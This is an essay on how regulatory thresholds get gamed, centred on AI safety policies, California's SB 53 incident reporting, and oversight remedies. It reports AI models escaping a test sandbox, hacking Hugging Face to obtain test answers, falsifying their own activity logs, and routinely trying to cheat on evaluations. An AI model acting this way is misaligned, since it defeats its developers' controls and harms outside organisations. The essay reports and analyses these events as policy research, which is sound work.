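Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the promised protection against model theft at the third safety level, ASL-3. The protection no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The timing suggests that the company could not fully meet the old standard and changed it. It may also have learned, while putting the safeguards in place, how hard it is to stop a trusted employee, but that difficulty would not make the model less dangerous. Six weeks before the change, Anthropic had also made its policy more demanding by adding a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons program, though no model was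 then close to it.

The largest retreat came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organization, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend partly on what its competitors do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Earlier that month, it had released Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on most of the automated tests for autonomous research that they could no longer show it was below the next threshold.

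Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good if rivals with weaker safeguards caught up within months. But it changed its policy because of competition, when a model was close to the threshold, so it is more accurate to say that Anthropic loosened the policy under pressure than that it corrected the policy after learning more. The same version added risk reports and outside review, which make it easier for others to judge what Anthropic does. These cannot replace a promise to stop, because a company can publish an alarming report and carry on.

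Some changes near a threshold have made the rules stricter. In August 2026, when it suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework and require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This was stricter than anything in the framework's April 2025 text. It also responded to new evidence, since OpenAI's own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI has issued the new requirements as announcements and early guidelines while it works on the framework, so it can change them even more easily than the framework.

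### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model against theft.

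The pause slowed OpenAI's work considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of tasks were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Automated monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation needed for the work it covered. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the Critical threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown.

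OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after its new security requirements were in place. On September 1, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally rated Astra as Critical, the first model it had rated at that level. It released the model to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

In between, OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In one set of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added systems that monitor for misuse and can stop a model that exceeds its instructions. At first, the company limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that these measures sufficiently minimized the risk.

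Crossing the threshold therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra but did not keep it off the market, since the framework allows the release of a Critical model with good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the 2025 revision, said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Without a stated standard, outsiders cannot tell whether refusing 91.5 percent of those requests, with other defenses behind the model, was more than enough or barely enough.

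### What the British tests add

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks, which had a weak point for models to find, and it has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

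Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra typically needed about 43 hours and $429 of computation, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours and $168. The models tested their own ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

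The experiment is mainly relevant to OpenAI's second condition, carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. It doesn't show that either model could defeat a real company's defenses, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, the models succeeded in all 23 attempts, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had exaggerated what they could do.

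Astra is therefore good evidence that companies don't always understate what their models can do. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of a vague threshold when it could have used Irregular's results to justify the looser one, and it accepted a costly delay. But it had other reasons to be strict, since the Hugging Face break-in had drawn attention to its security and a Critical rating is also advertising for a powerful model. Astra's abilities were also easy to demonstrate, because a working attack is hard to dispute. A company would be more tempted to understate a model's abilities if they were uncertain and the required safeguards did not yet exist.

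### Outside evaluators

One remedy is to have outsiders run the tests. In the Gujarat experiment, factories neither chose nor paid their auditors, but AI companies have not gone that far. OpenAI brought in Irregular to test for cyberattack capabilities and SecureBio, a nonprofit, to test for biological ones, but OpenAI decided what their findings meant for Astra's rating. Anthropic's policy provides for external review, but it includes rules for selecting the reviewers rather than leaving the choice to a regulator.

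A government institute such as AISI depends on developers for access to models, especially to versions with the safeguards switched off, though not for income. A company that expected a bad result could delay or refuse that access. Results can also come after a model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but published its results for the original Astra about three months after the public began using that model.

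Outside evaluators can also be less cautious than the company. A rule that relied only on Irregular's tests against fully hardened targets might have put Astra below Critical. Evaluators' findings are more useful as an additional reason to act than as grounds for overruling a company that has already decided its model is dangerous.

### Margins below the threshold

A company can build in a *safety margin* by setting the trigger below the level that concerns it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60, but each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a true score of 62 would still score below 60 about a third of the time. If the company acts at 50 instead, the chance of missing that model falls below 1 percent. But a harmless model with a true score of 52 would then trigger the safeguards about two-thirds of the time.

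An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without the stricter ASL-3 safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording required a margin but didn't specify its size, so Anthropic had to decide what was far enough. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

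A margin below the threshold could change the result of one of OpenAI's biology tests, which measures how well a model predicts which versions of a virus shell will assemble properly. The indicative threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. With a margin of 0.1, the trigger would be 0.500, and both models would have crossed it. Crossing it would not by itself make them Critical, because both were far below the thresholds on the three new tests.

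A safety margin below the threshold works best against random error and against improvements that users make after release, such as giving the model better tools. It works less well when a company deliberately chooses an easy test, because that can lower a score by more than any reasonable margin. Publishing the margin also creates a new threshold, although a model just below it is further from the dangerous level of capability.

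### Acting on "cannot rule it out"

The third remedy is a "cannot rule it out" standard, which requires a company to add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Normally a company adds them once it has shown that the model is dangerous, so it can release a model without them after an inconclusive test. Anthropic applied the stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI did the same for Astra on August 7, more than three weeks before it was confident in the rating.

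This standard removes much of the benefit of vague wording. If nobody can agree on what "many hardened systems" means, a company will struggle to prove whether a model can break into them, and under this standard that uncertainty counts against releasing the model without safeguards. The company also has a reason to develop better tests, since only a convincing test would spare it the expense of safeguards. A dishonest company could still design a test that made danger easy to rule out, so the standard works better when outsiders can see how the company reached its answer.

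The drawback is that models now do so well on many tests that companies can rarely use a low score as proof of safety. A strict version of the standard would eventually put almost every new model over the threshold, including many harmless ones, and users would have requests blocked as a result. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of security staff trying to find flaws before attackers do.

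A company that must act on mere doubt will also have to choose sooner between stopping and rewriting its promise. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause in the same month that its tests could no longer rule out the next level. None of the three remedies prevents such a rewrite. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then check the justification against the models the company was about to release, but the company still decides what the new text says.

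## AI incident rules that count only large single harms

Incident reporting laws, unlike compute thresholds and company safety policies, apply after a model has done damage. They have thresholds too, because a developer has to tell the government about an event only if it is serious enough. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state.

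### What developers must report

SB 53 requires developers to report every *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
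- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before someone suffers harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

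A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

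The oversight condition could exclude some very harmful attacks. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Because people directed the campaign, a similar one might not count as a catastrophic risk under the cyberattack provision, even if it did more than a billion dollars of damage.

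### How lawmakers narrowed the definition

The bill covered more incidents two months before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, gives the earlier wording:

| Subject | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
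| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or injury only |
| Deception of the developer | No need to show added risk | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk: people killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Catastrophic risk: what counts as one event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |

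The lower casualty figure broadened the law, but the other changes narrowed it. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions to opponents, which included limiting some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". If hackers stole a frontier model today, its developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. The thieves might not use the model for months, and the developer might never learn that they had used it.

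Opponents had some reasonable objections. Three business groups argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a million-dollar fine would be excessive for a paperwork error, according to a later analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A broad deception category could also produce many minor reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. If developers had to report every similar attempt to get around their controls, the state might collect reports that investigators rarely open, as the US Treasury does with millions of cash reports.

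The theft of a frontier model, however, is presumably rare. Lawmakers could have kept it reportable without creating much paperwork.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own testing.

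The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

Other developers then looked for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed an incident.

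At the hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold he meant.

### Too little harm or too little compute

One explanation is that the breach did too little harm. It killed or injured no one and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that it applied, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about falsified logs makes deception much easier to argue.

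The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply either. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and nothing suggests that it also meant to test whether the models would deceive the company. KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exception is narrower than that.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The models had attacked a real company without being told to, which suggests they could cause greater harm. But Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far less serious than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss, and point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make it more dangerous.

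The other explanation is that neither model counted as a frontier model because each took 10²⁶ operations or fewer to train. Bauer-Kahan raised this at the hearing as SB 53's "primary problem". She said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether any was complying with it now. Her first claim conflicts with reports that xAI's Grok 3 had already passed 10²⁶. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's two models passed it without knowing how much compute each one took.

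The harm requirement seems the more likely reason. After the breach, Snow's office briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, which would be odd if it thought their models were all too small. A spokesperson later pointed to the kind of incident rather than the size of the model, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the compute threshold may have mattered for at least one of Anthropic's incidents, since Guru testified that a "non frontier model" was involved.

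The July 2025 version of the bill would have reduced both obstacles. It required any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones. It also did not require deception to create added risk before it had to be reported.

Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI deliberately kept the breach below a reporting threshold. The company didn't plan the attack, and the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI also publicly identified its models, though officials say it had no duty to report. The law did not cover a break-in that caused little measurable damage. Industry groups lobbied for a narrower bill, but they did so openly and before there was a threshold to avoid.

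A definition this vague could still invite gaming later, because the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident. On August 10, 20 days after OpenAI's announcement, the company's representative told legislators that he could not yet legally classify the breach. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers currently can't tell whether to report without the information that a reporting law is supposed to produce.

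### Calls to change the law

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

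This would probably cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, since it depends on what a model's conduct could do rather than on deaths or financial losses. It would not help if the models were below the compute threshold. OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the added cost could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

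State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

Wiener has a good case on the harm requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, so no harm had to occur first. The definition specifically included models acting without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. If OpenAI's models were too small for SB 53, they would very likely have been too small for SB 1047.

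Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review covers only which models and developers it applies to. The text in ETO AGORA does not require anyone to review the definition of a critical safety incident, though legislators can still change it.

The state has taken other steps since the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the breach. In late August the legislature passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

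The narrow definition may have done little damage, because the public learned about the breach anyway. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than a report under SB 53 would have been. The law requires a report to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

However, voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, agreed to study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

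### Forty incidents of 900 million dollars

Even if California lowered its threshold, a rule that applies to each incident separately could still exclude smaller harms that add up to a large one. Suppose AI models carry out forty cyberattacks in a year, each causing $900 million in damage and no injuries. The total damage is $36 billion, but no attack passes the billion-dollar threshold. Similarly, forty attacks with AI-designed weapons could kill 50 people each, or 2,000 in total, and none would pass the threshold of more than 50 deaths.

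A 900-million-dollar cyberattack would be widely known even without a reporting law, but small harms are easier to miss. Forty million AI-run frauds that took 900 dollars each would cost 36 billion dollars, yet each victim might think they had just been unlucky. To see the total, someone would have to collect the cases and recognize what they had in common.

The July 2025 bill's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" might have allowed the state to add up frauds run by the same agents. SB 1047 counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Both worked somewhat like the rule that makes banks add up one customer's cash deposits. Neither would have added up forty unrelated accidents at forty companies, because those are not a single scheme or series.

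AI incidents are harder to add up than cash because a bank knows whose account it is, while a victim of hacking often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. At the August hearing, Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that attacks launched with frontier models would be very difficult to identify. Guru described attackers who split an attack into simple steps, giving some to less capable open models and the rest to frontier ones. Each developer sees only part of such an attack, and none may realize that its model contributed to the harm.

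### The European definition

The EU's AI Act has a lower bar for harm. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

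A single death is enough to meet the definition, which sets no dollar amount. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers also sets a five-day deadline for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack.

A developer following the code would have found it much harder to conclude that the Hugging Face breach was too minor to report. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models exclude models used only for research or development before release, so the unreleased model might not have been covered.

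European rules also consider incidents individually. Each of the forty cyberattacks would probably be reportable as serious harm to property, so officials could add them up, unlike in California, where officials would not receive the reports. Millions of 900-dollar frauds might still go uncounted if no single loss qualified as serious.

### The case for adapting as harms appear

A narrow reporting rule would matter less if society could cope with AI harms as they came. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for relying mainly on this kind of resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments are slow to reorganize their work around a new technology, even one that improves quickly. That would give people time to notice problems and respond.

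Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can predict AI's dangers well enough to choose the right preventive measures, and that the wrong ones can make society more fragile. For example, if a government restricts powerful models to a few companies, everyone else has less chance to study them and build defenses. The economy also comes to depend on those companies, so one failure could affect everyone.

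Many defenses also work better outside the model. When someone asks a model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice, the request doesn't show whether they are a criminal, but an email provider can see that the same sender has written to 100,000 strangers. Better email filters and faster software updates also protect against human criminals, so they are useful even if predictions about AI are wrong.

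The response to the Hugging Face breach partly supports this view. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, OpenAI redesigned its test environment, and Anthropic found its own incidents because it had heard about OpenAI's. But Anthropic could learn from the breach only because it was public. Narayanan and Kapoor favor incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so a law that misses most early warnings fits their strategy poorly.

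### When damage outpaces repair

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the assumption that society will keep recovering. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society. These harms interact until society collapses after a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

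A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If AI incidents do 12 units of damage a month and people can repair 10, unrepaired damage grows by 2 units a month and reaches 100 after 50 months. If every 10 units of existing damage also reduce monthly repairs by 1 unit, damage passes 100 in the 19th month, by which time repairs have almost stopped.

A rule triggered only by single incidents above 50 units would never apply, while one triggered when total unrepaired damage passed 50 would apply in the 14th month, leaving about five months to act. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right, however, if incidents did only 9 units of damage a month, because people could then repair everything as it happened.

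The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether repair can keep up, and some cybersecurity figures are worrying. Guru told legislators that the average time attackers took to start exploiting a newly discovered software flaw fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days by 2023, and that they now often start before a fix exists. She also said that about 50 organizations using one of Anthropic's models had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and that fixing flaws quickly had become harder than finding them.

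These figures describe one field and come from a company that sells AI for cybersecurity. They are also partly good news, since defenders can't fix a flaw until they know about it. Kasirzadeh's broader argument rests on a scenario and on reasoning about complex systems, so it shows how harms could accumulate but not that they are now accumulating faster than society can recover.

### Losing influence without an incident

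In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that need not involve any accident, attack or rebellious AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

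Suppose a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If workers strike or leave the country, the government soon runs short of money. If AI replaces most workers and the government instead collects that 60 percent from a few AI companies, it has more reason to please those companies. They can use their influence to get laws that help them replace more workers. Each decision to automate a job may save money without harming anyone enough to count as an incident.

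People might keep their influence in other ways. Politicians still court the votes of pensioners, who do not work, and citizens could own shares in AI companies or tax them heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and laws may weaken too once institutions no longer depend on people to function. Like Kasirzadeh, they argue that this could happen but do not measure whether it has.

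### What a resilience strategy has to notice

A government needs warnings before serious harm occurs so that it can adapt in time. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had been required to report that its agents were getting around their controls, officials could have asked what it was doing to stop them before the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report events that would change the government's understanding of a risk, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. To limit the burden, developers could report many of these events together at regular intervals and save urgent reports for emergencies.

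A government also needs to know how much damage remains unrepaired. For cyberattacks, it could track how many serious flaws are still unfixed, how long fixes take, and how often the same weakness causes another incident. A growing backlog would be a warning even if every attack were small, and officials could measure it without proving which attacks involved AI.

Neither measure would detect the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They recommend tracking, for example, the share of economic activity that goes to people rather than AI. A government could also count how many of its decisions an official can still understand and reverse. Choosing a threshold for action would be hard, because a fall in wages as a share of income could mean that people are losing power or that they are working less and living well on other income.

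## Which threshold designs resist gaming

Most of the fixes in these cases targeted a single tactic. American banks add up a customer's cash for the day because people split deposits, and the limit on performance density leaves a designer nothing to gain by cutting an AI chip into four. Neither fix would expose a false figure on a form. The Gujarat experiment addressed that problem by no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Every fix also imposes some burden even when nobody is gaming the rule, so an authority has to work out which tactics are easy for the people it regulates.

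| Remedy | Stopping short | Splitting | Misreporting | Small steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise gradually | Yes | No | No | Partly | More levels to administer |
| Adding up related actions | No | Yes | No | Yes, within the period | Records of many harmless actions |
| A ratio that splitting leaves unchanged | No | Yes | No | No | Duties for small, efficient products |
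| Auditors whom the firm neither chooses nor pays | No | No | Yes | No | Fees that cover real checks |
| Random inspection | No | No | Yes | No | Inspectors' time |
| A safety margin below the dangerous level | Partly | No | Partly | No | Duties for harmless cases |
| Unpredictable criteria | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Poor notice, and needless caution |
| A general anti-avoidance rule | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Disputes about purpose |
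| Several indicators, any one of which is enough | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | More measuring, and more harmless cases |
| A power to designate cases below the line | Yes, if officials notice | Yes, if officials notice | No | Yes, if officials notice | Discretion and delay |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Researchers tested outside auditors in a randomized experiment, but only in combination with three other changes. The density limit's effect follows from arithmetic. Economic theory and a few studies of policing and taxation support most of the others.

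### Duties that rise with size

A duty that rises gradually removes the reward for stopping at one point, so nobody in the earlier example stopped at 100 once a charge of 2 per extra unit replaced the fixed cost of 60. Many duties can't rise gradually, since a firm either has a works council or doesn't, but a legislature can divide one large jump into several small ones. Suppose it replaces the single cost of 60 with six costs of 10, at sizes of 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 150. A unit is worth 10, so people now stop at a threshold only if they would otherwise end up less than one unit over it, rather than less than six. If people are spread evenly across sizes, the total output they give up falls by five-sixths. France's five-year rule postpones the jump at 50 employees but doesn't make it smaller.

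Gradual duties can make splitting more attractive. With a charge of 2 on each unit above 100, someone with a total of 300 owes 400, compared with 60 under the fixed cost. Three transactions of 100 avoid either charge, so splitting now saves 400 instead of 60. To remove that saving, the charge has to start at the first unit. At 1 per unit, a total of 300 costs 300 whether it comes in one piece or thirty. Surat's market for emission permits has this advantage. But a charge from the first unit brings every small actor under the rule, and sparing small actors is a main reason for having a threshold.

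A gradual charge also gives more firms a reason to misreport. A firm with 300 units gains nothing by claiming 290 under the fixed cost, but it saves a little under a charge per unit. Every other firm above the threshold can gain in the same way, so the authority can no longer concentrate its checks on firms near 100.

### Inspections drawn by lot

A firm has a reason to misreport if it gains more than the fine multiplied by its chance of being caught. Suppose 100 plants could each save $1,000 by reporting false readings, and the fine is $5,000. Any inspection rate above 20 percent would deter them all, but the regulator can afford only ten inspections. If it spreads them evenly, each plant faces a 10 percent chance of inspection and an expected fine of $500, so all 100 cheat. If it instead picks 40 plants at random, tells them, and inspects ten of those 40, each faces a 25 percent chance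 and stops cheating. The other 60 keep cheating, but the regulator has cut cheating by 40 percent without spending more.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, prove that police who want to minimize crime should either watch everyone equally or divide people into two groups and watch one more closely. Adding more groups brings no further gain. Police should spread their effort evenly if a low inspection rate already deters many people and a higher one adds little, and concentrate it on one group if a low rate deters hardly anyone. The groups can be arbitrary, but people have to know which one they are in, because they can't respond to a risk they don't know about.

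Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders do something similar with speeding. They announce in the media which stretch of highway they will monitor during a given six-hour period, but not the radar's exact location, which direction it covers or how long it will run. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that on the two main highways, a driver on an announced stretch had a 20 to 24 percent chance of passing a working radar, compared with 1 or 2 percent at other times. The effect on speeding from 2000 to 2003 was modest by comparison, a reduction of between 2 and 19 percent depending on the road and the statistical model. These results are fairly trustworthy because the police set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it almost mechanically, so they were not choosing the days when people drove worst.

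The method fails if people can easily move to the unwatched group. A Belgian driver could avoid an announced highway only by taking country roads with low limits and traffic lights, but American factories near a pollution monitor that ran every sixth day could do their dirtiest work on the other five. Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan could take another route around a checkpoint they knew about. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that when police there randomized where and how often they set up checks in an experiment, night accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent. A regulator can safely announce how often it inspects, but it should announce the place and date only if avoiding them is difficult.

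### Criteria that people cannot predict

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended not telling civil service candidates which topics their examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite him as an early advocate of deliberate uncertainty. They also describe how some American law schools, which knew the formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings, gamed it by cutting full-time enrollment to raise median test scores or by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

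Suppose a hospital has ten hours to divide between two tasks. An hour on the first earns 1.1 points and an hour on the second earns 1, but only the hospital knows which is easier. If the regulator announces that each task counts for half of the score, the hospital spends all ten hours on the first and gets 5.5, whereas dividing its time equally would get 5.25. Suppose the regulator instead says a coin toss will decide which task counts. Spending all ten hours on the first task then earns either 11 points or nothing, which is still 5.5 on average. Dividing the time equally earns either 5.5 or 5, which is still 5.25 on average. A hospital that dislikes risk will give up a quarter of a point on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing, so it does both tasks.

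In Ederer and colleagues' model, hidden weights do worse than published ones if the hospital doesn't mind risk, if the regulator already knows which task is easier, or if it matters little whether the hospital does both tasks. An employer who sets pay by coin toss also has to offer higher average pay to make up for the risk. A regulator pays no wages, so the people it regulates would usually bear the risk without compensation.

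Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can remove restraint, or it can deter people from going as far as a published threshold would allow. Suppose the penalty for crossing is 60, each unit is worth 10, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110. Each extra unit in that range adds 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing, which raises the expected penalty by only 3, so nobody stops. People no longer cluster at 100, but they no longer hold back either. If the penalty is 600, each extra unit raises the expected penalty by 30, and most people near the range stop at 90, including someone who wanted to reach 95 and could have done so under a published threshold of 100.

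Jelnov and Klunover (2021), in *Speed limits*, study a regulator who sets a fixed fine for exceeding some level of a harmful activity without knowing how much each person values the activity. They show that, under certain conditions, punishing at random minimizes harm even when strict enforcement would cost nothing. They suggest this could explain why competent governments sometimes enforce a law vaguely.

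Punishing people under a rule they could not have known conflicts with the basic legal principle of fair notice. An unpublished threshold also lets officials favor their friends and gives an advantage to anyone who learns it from a former official. States that leave their red lines vague do not answer to a court, but their rivals can still misjudge where those lines are.

An authority can avoid much of this by publishing the rule and keeping secret only how it checks compliance. In a suburb of Prague, officials sent speeding tickets only to drivers who were at least 14 kilometers per hour over the limit, and never announced that margin. Radar records show no cluster of drivers just below it. After receiving a ticket, drivers mostly slowed to slightly under the posted limit, the only threshold they knew. None of them could complain that they lacked fair notice, because the hidden margin only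 made enforcement more lenient. An AI evaluator can similarly publish the abilities it tests for and keep the questions secret.

### Rules against avoidance in general

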